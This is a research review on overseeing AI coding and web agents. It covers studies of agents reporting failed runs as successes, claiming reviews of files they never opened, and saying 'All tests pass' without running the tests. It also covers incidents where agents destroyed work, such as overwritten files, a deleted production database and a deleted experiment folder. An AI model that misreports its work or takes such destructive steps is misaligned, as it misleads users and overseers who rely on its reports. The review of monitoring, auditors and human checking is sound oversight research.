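The first three rows show how many of the failed runs the agent reported as successes. A user looking at a list of completed sessions needs to know how many of the reported successes are failures, which also depends on how often the agent succeeds. In the customer-service tests, 8,146 runs succeeded and 616 failed runs ended with a report of success. If the agent also reported success in every successful run, about 7% of the reported successes were false.

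The robot results show the same effect. The best system reported success 57 times, and three of those reports (5%) were false. The other two systems failed more often, and about 27% of their reported successes were false. On the harder web tasks, agents failed so often that a report of completion was more likely to be wrong than right. In one of these tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item, received a forged success message and ended the run without checking the order.

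In customer service, the share of failures reported as successes varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to justify the claim of success without checking it. The share also varied by setting. It was 45% for the airline and 47% for the shop but only 3% for the telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem had gone away. Independent checking may explain the difference, but Advani had only one such setting and treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

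Smyth and colleagues measured whether an agent had opened the files it claimed to have reviewed, which is simpler than measuring whether it succeeded. They ran 12 models on up to five review tasks, 20 times each. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review; in 27% it didn't mention the gap, and in 20% it admitted it.

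The researchers also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues chose large, interconnected sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates apply to demanding reviews and will be lower for easy ones.

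The 37% figure from real coding sessions is the closest to ordinary use, but it doesn't mean that 37% of the jobs failed, because some of the false claims were minor. In one session, an agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14 instead of 10. Other false claims were serious. Of the 435 reports, 100 contained more than one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% had overstated what the work achieved, often when the agent had made real edits and tests had passed.

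A second AI model can check these reports, with mixed results. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service runs had succeeded. Shown one false success and one real one, the best judge would pick out the false one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple classifier based on word patterns did much better. A person who reviewed the 10% of runs rated most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes using the classifier's ratings, but only 13% using the best judge's. However, half of the classifier's warnings were false, and it was much less accurate when moved between airline and shop runs.

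Yang and colleagues had more success with GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, which they instructed to compare each claim in a report with the record of the session. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its warnings were right. When they simply asked it to look for such claims, it found 60%. But this method can only catch a report that conflicts with the record or goes beyond it. If an agent writes faulty billing code and truthfully reports that all the checks passed, the method will miss the fault because the report contains no false claim.

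### Errors that users found late

Leth, a software developer, had a website feature that notified search engines whenever a page changed. It reported how many pages it had submitted, but the service had rejected all of them. Like the valve light at Three Mile Island, the count showed only that the feature had sent requests. Leth discovered the problem only while looking for something else. Leth later read through three months of notes and found two more features that had shipped with similarly unreliable reports of success.

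The sessions in Yang and colleagues' study include several errors that came to light only after the agent had announced success:

- An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". The user saw that the pull request still had conflicts. The agent had uploaded the code to the wrong repository.
- An agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result belonged to an older version, and the new one hadn't started.
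- An agent tested a plugin on its own with a simulated connection, and it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that it should now start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung.

In all three cases the evidence was real, but it was about a different destination, version or set of conditions from the one the user cared about.

An unchecked step can also destroy the work. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move the contents of a folder into a new one. According to the AI Incident Database, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Slashdot, citing Gupta's description, reports that because the destination didn't exist, each file the agent moved overwrote the one before, and only the last survived. The agent reported the loss after several failed searches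 for the files. Listing the new folder before moving anything would have shown that it didn't exist.

An agent's report of failure can be wrong too. Also in July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin. He had complained in an earlier post, quoted by TechTarget, of "fake data, fake reports" and a false account of a test. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he recovered it manually, as Fortune (2025) reported.

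Agents rarely correct such mistakes without help. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 problems that developers had objected to. In 23% of these problems, the agent had misreported its own work, and this share grew over time even as problems became less frequent overall. Most conversations didn't show whether the problem was resolved, but in those that did, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in only 3% of cases. The study couldn't count errors that developers never noticed, which matter most here.

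In Yang and colleagues' cases, sorting out a disputed report typically took three more messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of the agent's time. One case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These figures don't include the time the user spent reading and thinking between messages, or any harm done before the user noticed the problem.

### The "Looks Fine to Me" experiment

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch errors that produce no signal. They gave each of 36 participants six short Python tasks and a coding agent to write the code. Six participants rated their Python skills as beginner, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. The code for each task had to pass automatic checks. Participants couldn't see what the checks covered, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs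 and question the agent.

The agent's first version was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it was wrong but passed the checks. In the last two, it failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, in varying order, then saw their results and did another three.

Of the 72 silent errors, 71 had a recorded outcome, and participants fixed 28 of those, or 39%. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their code met every requirement. For the 43 errors they missed, 34 of the ratings were 4 or 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error, at 4.30 against 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second. Asking users how confident they are is therefore a poor way to find out whether they have checked enough.

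Most participants did check the code. The table follows the 71 cases through the main route to a fix.

| Stage | Cases that got this far |
|---|---|
| Silent error, with the outcome recorded | 71 |
| The participant did at least one extra check | 65 |
| A check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| The participant recognised the error | 30 |
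| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors without a check aimed at a specific risk, bringing the total to 28. Misses most often came from the choice of check. In 23 of the 43 misses, participants only ran a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In another six, they did nothing beyond the required checks. In five, they tested for a risk that wasn't the problem, in five they didn't understand evidence that exposed the error, and in four they recognised the error but didn't manage to fix it.

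The billing task shows why a generic check fails. The code had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. With some made-up amounts, four possible checks would give these results:

| Check | Correct code | Faulty code | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent whether the code is right | "Yes" | Probably "yes" | Unlikely |
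| One approved charge of $40 | $40 | $40 | No |
| An approved charge of $40 and a cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 | No |
| An approved charge of $40 and a refund of $40 | $0 | $40 | Yes |

The check with the cancelled charge tests a real requirement, but the faulty code passes it because it handles cancellations correctly. Only a check that includes a refund can distinguish the two versions.

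Billing was also the easiest of the six tasks. Participants caught the billing error in nine of 12 cases, but the timetable error in only one of 12.

| Task | Silent error | Input that exposes it | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the final sort | The same tag in both forms | 6 of 12 |
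| Waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request listed second | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment status | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not the latest | Readings out of time order | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Counts each member once in total, not once per class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Timetable | Merges classes that only touch | One class ending as the next begins | 1 of 12 |

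Because the catch rate depended so much on the task, 39% isn't a general estimate of how many silent errors people find. The tasks were also short, and the researchers had planted the errors.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the error. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the error (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of silent errors and beginners fixed 17%, but more experience with AI agents didn't help.

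In the second round, participants fixed 18 of 35 silent errors, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to do an extra check, but more of their checks targeted specific risks, and they recognised the errors more often. They had just seen which of their earlier solutions were wrong, which may have taught them what to look for, though practice could also explain the improvement.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. When a silent error directly followed a task with a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because the second group had just six participants and the tasks in the two groups differed. Over the whole experiment, participants caught about 39% of the silent errors that came before a visible failure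 and 40% of those that came after. It would be unwise to rely on one agent's red status to make a user check the next green one more carefully.

### Choosing a test that would expose the error

How much a passed test should reassure the user depends on whether faulty work would have failed it. Suppose the chance that the work contains a particular error is p, and the test would expose that error with probability d. If correct work always passes, the chance that the error is still there after a pass is:

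$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an error is present. If a test would expose the error 90% of the time, a pass reduces that chance to about 2%. If the test would expose it half the time, the chance falls to 11%. If the test can't expose it at all, as with rerunning the supplied billing example, the chance stays at 20% however many times the user repeats the test.

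A user can find a more revealing test in four steps:

1. **Name what could be wrong.** Go through the original request and turn each requirement into a possible error, such as "refunds don't reduce the total". Requirements that the supplied example doesn't cover are a good place to start. One participant in the experiment noticed that the example for the tag task never mixed capital and small letters, tried it, and found the error.
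2. **Choose a test that would show it.** Find an input for which correct and faulty work would give different results, and write down the correct answer before running the test. For Stoica's database, this would mean storing a random value and reading it back, since the code couldn't calculate a random value from a pattern. If every plausible result would look fine, the test can't expose the error.
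3. **Read the result.** Compare it with the answer written down earlier, and confirm that the test ran on the right version, in the right place and under realistic conditions. The agent that reported a healthy service had a real result from the wrong version.
4. **Record on the status what nobody has tested.** "Completed" can then stay on the screen without suggesting that somebody has checked everything.

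The agent can save time by writing and running the tests, but the user should choose at least some of the errors to test for and work out the expected answers independently. An agent that has misunderstood how refunds work could repeat the mistake in its test, and the faulty code would then pass.

The steps also work for tasks that don't involve code. If a browsing agent reports that it has returned an item, the shop may not have registered the return. The user can check the order page, since the agent's confirmation message can't rule this out. If an agent reports that it has reviewed forty documents, the user can ask about a detail from one in the middle, or compare the list of documents with the files the agent opened.

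For the billing task, the finished row might read "Completed. Passed: refund equal to charge gives $0. Not tested: partial refunds, refunds with no matching charge." Anyone who opens the session later can start by testing partial refunds.

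## Reviewing the record of a finished run

A test can show that a result is right without showing what the agent did to produce it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It made room by deleting the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project passed its checks, so the loss was visible only in the trace.

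### What a trace contains and what a summary leaves out

Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research, produces a fairly typical trace. It begins with the user's request and the agent's plan. The trace then lists the agent's actions under each step of the plan, with its reasons for them and a short summary. Screenshots show the browser at regular intervals, and the agent's answer comes last.

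Most steps in a trace have no bearing on the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) marked the steps that someone would need to see to check the answer in each of 96 runs by web agents. An average run had 12 steps, and only three of them were needed. The others included page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The marking took about 20 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per run, so a user with three finished agents could spend more than half an hour reading before correcting anything.

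Skipping to the last step of the record doesn't help much in finding an error. In 84% of the failed coding and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step looked correct and the error came earlier.

Many users read only the agent's final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 tool calls, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

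A report has to be shorter than the log, so this isn't a fault in itself. The difficulty is that the missing actions include the ones that would support the claims. The researchers found these examples when they checked claims by hand:

- An agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files for text but never running them.
- An agent reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log ended with a status check and no upload.
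- An agent reported that it had created a pull request, but the log contained no command to create one.

Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps, and the further their work departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. A report can therefore be a poor guide to the order of events, even if the outcome it describes is true. The comparison used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing.

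### Three tasks at once

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of whether a better display helps people catch errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants used Magentic-UI to run three web tasks at the same time. The table counts only attempts that finished.

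| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order | 1 of 9 | The log listed an item that wasn't in the cart |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | Usually, the agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
| Work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a child's ticket price |

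The participant with the wrong pizza order had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items, but the cart held only two. The participant read and believed the log, and would have seen the error by opening the cart.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although the aquarium has a separate price for residents. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

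These results don't show how often users catch an agent's mistakes, because they combine those mistakes with the users' own. Participants could also change the plan or try again, and the tool was new to them. But some had doubts and still didn't check. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Three ways to summarise a trace

For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. The 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and decided whether each answer was correct. They could also consult the full trace.

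The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary was a short explanation of the answer, with links to the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
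| Average time per answer | 391 sec | 390 sec | 525 sec |

The difference between 39% and 65% is six judgements out of 23. Each design had its own three tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants spent the most time on the list of requirements and assumptions and opened the full trace more often when using it, which could also explain some of the improvement. One participant found the list confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them.

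When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

But a run with a wrong answer can have the same outline as a run with the right one. For the aquarium task, a sensible agent would open the ticket page, find the prices, multiply by four visits and compare the total with the price of a pass. The outline would be the same if the agent had made up the child's price.

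Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 85% of those with wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then lowers the chance of an error only from 50% to 47%. An unreasonable process is much stronger evidence, because 75% of the runs that look unreasonable have wrong answers. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. Looking for missing steps is therefore worthwhile, but finding none is only weak evidence that the answer is right.

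### Faster, no more accurate and more confident

The third study tested an interface that added requirements and assumptions to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text or screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in units of the usual spread of the results:

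$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1}\right) \times \frac{\text{average with new interface} - \text{average with original}}{s}$$

Here s is the standard deviation, pooled across the two groups. The first bracket corrects for small samples, and df is the number of results minus two. When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the original. The difference of 41 seconds is 0.67 of the standard deviation of 62 seconds, and the correction reduces it to 0.65. The sign is negative because the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

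| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 sec | 230 sec | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

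The intervals are wide. The interval for speed includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no improvement, and the interval for confidence in missed errors barely excludes zero.

Accuracy rose slightly because participants accepted more of the right answers, two of which they had rejected with the original trace. Judging by the published averages, they caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24.

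The change in confidence matters more. With the original trace, participants were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful reason to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence no longer helped them decide when to check again.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Many participants also repeated the task themselves in a browser, which could have hidden a difference in accuracy between the interfaces. People reviewing several agents would probably do that less often.

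### Other displays

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with HANSEL, which reopens the web pages behind an answer with the agent's searches and filters still in place. In a test with 14 people, participants took 130 seconds to reach a correct judgement with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. Their accuracy was 82% with it and 75% without, but the difference wasn't significant. Their confidence was 6.05 out of 7 with it and 4.82 without.

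A diagram of the process did better in another experiment. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned finished runs into diagrams in which users could open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Twenty people reviewed office tasks, such as screening job applicants. They correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram, compared with 7 of 23 with only the chat, a progress list and the output.

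Wu and colleagues' experiment may have had a better result partly because its comparison was easier to beat, since participants in the Microsoft studies always had the full trace. Every run in the experiment also contained an error, so a diagram that only made people more suspicious would have raised their scores. But people succeeded mainly when they compared several sources, such as the request, the diagram and the output. Comparing sources would also help with the aquarium task, since a diagram that showed the child's price going into the calculation without a web page as its source would reveal that the price was an estimate.

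Participants were more accurate as well as faster with AgentGUI, the dashboard with a pixel-art office. They answered 93% of questions correctly with it and 80% with the older viewer, although part of the difference comes from one participant who scored 50% with the older viewer. They saved the most time on questions about what the agent had produced and how long each part of its work had taken. The questions were about known kinds of fact, so the accuracy figures don't show whether people could detect errors.

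None of these experiments asked people to approve or reject code. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) leaves open whether traces help with that decision, and proposes measuring how often reviewers approve incorrect changes when shown the code alone, the full trace, or selected evidence from the trace.

### What a second model can check

AgentGUI also has an automatic auditor, a second model that reviews an agent's work after the agent stops. The auditor turns the task into a list of criteria, looks for evidence of each one in the trace and the files, and writes a report. If something is missing, the agent receives the report and resumes work.

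Zhao and colleagues tested the auditor on agents that had to produce 15 files from a fictional patient's medical records. The agents used small models of four sizes, with 50 runs for each size. The auditor used a larger model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Parameters in the agent's model | Completion before the audit | Completion after one audit |
|---|---|---|
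| 0.8 billion | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The model with 4 billion parameters improved most because it had often tried to save files where it had no permission. The auditor detected that the files were missing, and the agent saved them again. The audits accounted for no more than 1% of the tokens used.

But the scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so a file with the wrong patient's blood pressure would have counted as complete. The auditor also ran only when the task was incomplete, so the experiment couldn't measure how often it would send an agent back to redo finished work. Some of the improvement may have come from giving the agents another turn.

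Finding a mistake within a long trace is harder. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in hundreds of failed runs, then asked six models to find it. The best model found the exact step in 27% of coding runs and 32% of computer-use runs. When answers within three steps of the mistake also counted as correct, the best scores rose to 49% and 54%, so a model's answer can still show the user roughly where to start reading.

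The first mistake is worth finding because others tend to follow it. In the coding runs, 3% of the steps that came right after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that came right after a wrong one. A user who fixes only the last visible error may leave its cause in place.

The models were better at deciding whether a run had failed, but they still made many mistakes. On coding runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failures, but also about 55% of the sound runs (calculated from the published figures). Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32% of the failures and 17% of the sound runs. If one run in ten fails, about six in seven of GPT-5.5's warnings would be false.

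The successors to these models may do better, but *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models weren't consistently better at finding the step that caused a failure. Training models for this task and preparing the trace better may help more. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on traces labelled by people, and it found first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a method that filters out irrelevant parts of the trace identified the responsible agent in 72% of cases and the exact step in 50%.

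A warning may correctly identify one error in a run but miss others. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection of 148 traces in which people found 841 errors, an average of nearly six per trace.

A second model is most useful for narrow questions that can be answered from the record. It can check whether the agent ran a test after its last edit, or whether a price in the agent's answer appears on any page the agent opened. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra caught far more false claims when they told it to compare each claim with the record.

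When a model reviews the log, the result still depends on the model and its instructions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small model decide whether the log supported agents' claims. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%.

A second model that reviews the trace may miss errors that depend on information missing from it. If the agent never opened the page with resident prices, the second model may not detect that those prices exist, and it can't determine where the family lives unless somebody has said so. It may also misinterpret the request in the same way as the first model. The user still has to supply these facts or check a source outside the trace.

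### Shortcuts that developers use

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from one company. The developers rarely watched agents at work and did most of their checking afterwards. Some read every line of important code, but many relied on shortcuts.

One way developers reviewed a finished run was to read the agent's plan and assume that the agent had followed it. A developer who did this said of the agent, "I don't care what it does in between." Agents abandon more than a quarter of their planned steps on average, so the plan is a poor record of what happened. But Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that developers were no more likely to correct the code later when the agent had departed from its plan, so a departure isn't by itself a sign of bad work.

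Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, but the "Looks Fine to Me" experiment showed that code can pass its checks and still be wrong. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if the tests fully captured what the product manager or designer wanted. People would then have to review the tests instead, which is worthwhile if the tests are shorter and easier to understand than the code.

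Skimming was another shortcut. Developers looked over function names, checked that the agent hadn't missed important files, or read its explanation of the changes. One asked the agent for a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming can reveal a missing or unnecessary part, but a developer who skims will probably miss a wrong calculation inside a sensibly named function.

Developers working with unfamiliar tools tended to trust the agent because they couldn't judge its work. "I usually will have to trust the model", one said. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but both can misread an ambiguous prompt in the same way.

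The shortcuts are understandable, partly because one review is often not enough. When an agent fixes a problem, it may change other parts of the code, so the developer has to review everything again. A written list of requirements makes this quicker, because the developer can reuse it after each fix.

### A worked summary for the aquarium task

The aquarium task shows what such a list could look like. The user asked how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save with annual passes if they visited four times in a year. The prices below are invented.

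Suppose the agent answers that the family would save $160. The user or the software should write the requirements before the run, so that the agent can't leave out the ones it failed to meet. After the run, the software can link each requirement to its evidence and put the unresolved ones first:

| Requirement | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Price for the five-year-old | **Not found** | The agent estimated $30 a visit, and no page shows this price |
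| Price for two adults | Found | Official ticket page: $40 each |
| Price for the two-year-old | Found | Official ticket page: free under four |
| A pass that covers all four people | Found | Official membership page: $280 a year |
| Correct calculation | Recalculated | 4 × ($40 + $40 + $30) − $280 = $160 |

The label "Found" is safer than a green tick because it only indicates where the evidence is, and the user can open the page to confirm it. Nobody has tested whether this wording would prevent the false confidence seen in the Microsoft study.

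The assumptions go in a separate list, with the effect of each one on the answer:

| The agent assumed | If this is wrong |
|---|---|
| The family lives outside Washington State | Residents pay $10 less per adult and $5 less for the child, so the saving falls to $60 |
| The family will visit on Saturdays | Weekday tickets cost $8 less each, so the saving falls to $64 |

The user can now look up the child's price and correct the answer, which changes by $4 for every dollar of error in the estimate. The assumptions matter more than that estimate, because if the family lives in Washington and visits on weekdays, four visits cost $244 with ordinary tickets and the pass would cost $36 more.

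## Setting how many agents one person runs

Each extra agent brings more questions to answer and more finished work to check. In the early 2000s, researchers developed a simple formula for how many robots one operator can control, and it gives a useful first estimate for AI agents.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the person then spends getting it going again. The share of the person's time that one robot takes up is:

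$$\text{share} = \frac{IT}{IT + NT}$$

If each robot takes a quarter of the person's time, the person can handle four. Fan-out is therefore one divided by the share:

$$FO = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose an AI agent runs alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the user's attention, perhaps because the user has to answer a question and assign the next task. The formula gives 12/4 + 1 = 4 agents, so three are working while the user deals with the fourth.

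Those 4 minutes don't include checking the work. If checking takes another 4 minutes, the interaction time is 8 minutes and the answer falls to 12/8 + 1 = 2.5. The user can then run two agents with time to spare, or run three that sometimes have to wait for the user.

### Adding the time that agents wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied operators of unmanned aircraft. They added waiting time (WT), which runs from when an aircraft needs attention until the operator starts to deal with it:

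$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If each agent in the example also waits 2 minutes for the user, the answer is 12/(8 + 2) + 1 = 2.2.

The correction treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That makes sense for an aircraft that may fly into danger while it waits. A coding agent that waits two minutes for an answer usually loses only those two minutes, so a user who doesn't mind the delay can reasonably run more than 2.2 agents.

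In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The researchers compared four levels of computer help, with three people at each level. At the highest level, the system armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

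| Why an aircraft waited | Average wait |
|---|---|
| The operator hadn't noticed that it needed attention | 264 sec |
| The operator was working out what to do and giving the command | 82 sec |
| The operator was busy with another aircraft | 35 sec |

Problems the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When the prediction included waiting time, the predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by 36% to 67% in the harder session. The smallest drop, 36%, was for the most automated system, so even operators with little routine work lost a lot of time to problems they hadn't noticed.

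People struggled most with a display that highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each display, so the evidence is weak, but an agent dashboard that helps people plan could have the same effect.

Good alerts should shorten waits caused by not noticing. But in the example, removing all the waiting raises the number of agents only from 2.2 to 2.5, and cutting the checking time from 4 minutes to 2 would raise it by the same amount.

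### Where the formula fails for AI agents

The formula uses averages, but agents' run times vary widely. Sometimes two agents finish together and one has to wait, and at other times the user has nothing to do.

The table shows the effect on the example with rounds of 12 minutes of work and 8 minutes of attention. In the steady case, every round follows those times exactly. In the uneven case, both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages, so most times are short and a few are very long. The user responds as soon as they are free.

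| Agents | Rounds an hour, steady | Rounds an hour, uneven | Average wait per round, uneven | User's time taken, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | None | 40% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3 min | 69% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 8 min | 87% |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 14 min | 95% |

The user can never complete more than 7.5 rounds an hour, because each takes 8 minutes of attention. With uneven times, the second agent adds 2.2 rounds an hour, the third adds 1.3 and the fourth adds 0.6. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, this user should stop at two agents.

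People also don't leave a machine alone for as long as it could run. Olsen and Wood tested the formula in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots searching a maze. When they measured neglect time in advance by letting each robot run until it got stuck, the result was consistently too high. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they set short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones.

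*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. If the user in the first example checks on an agent after 6 minutes when it could have run for 12, the formula gives 2.5 agents instead of 4. A better model won't raise that number until the user learns to leave agents alone for longer.

The formula's most serious problem is that it has no term for errors that nobody notices. An agent counts as fine until its performance visibly drops. Olsen and Goodrich recognised this problem with robots, since a robot moving quickly towards its target may be entering a dead end. *Long-running coding agents* (Hall, 2026) gives an equivalent example for agents, in which six sessions all show "working" while two build the same feature, one waits for a test that will never end, and another keeps rewriting a file to satisfy an impossible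 request.

As a result, the formula gives a higher number of agents for people who check carelessly. In the "Looks Fine to Me" experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised a silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If those were the interaction times for agents that run alone for 12 minutes, the formula would give 2.1 agents for the person who recognised the error and 3.1 for the person who missed it.

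Interaction time also grows with the number of agents, because the user has to recall what each one was doing. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. They expected understanding the situation would probably limit fan-out the most.

Olsen and Wood found some support for this when they varied the speed of one type of robot. People kept an average of 4.4 robots active at the slowest speed and 1.6 at the fastest. Using the formula, they calculated that each interaction took about 40% more effort with 4.4 robots than with 1.6. In the example with 8 minutes of attention, if each additional agent adds one minute to every interaction, the limit falls from 2.5 agents to about 2.3.

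A robot's situation is also usually visible on a map, but an agent's may depend on a decision made an hour ago. *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026) describes the strain of holding several problems in mind while worrying about what any agent might be "quietly getting wrong". It cites programmer Simon Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel can leave a person exhausted by 11 a.m.

### Complacency under load

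The formula also counts every minute of attention as equally effective, no matter how many other tasks the user is doing. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people in a flight simulation. Participants kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the system missed.

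The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were much worse at catching the system's failures than people with switching reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Complacency therefore arose when people had both a predictable system and other work to do, as someone running several agents normally does.

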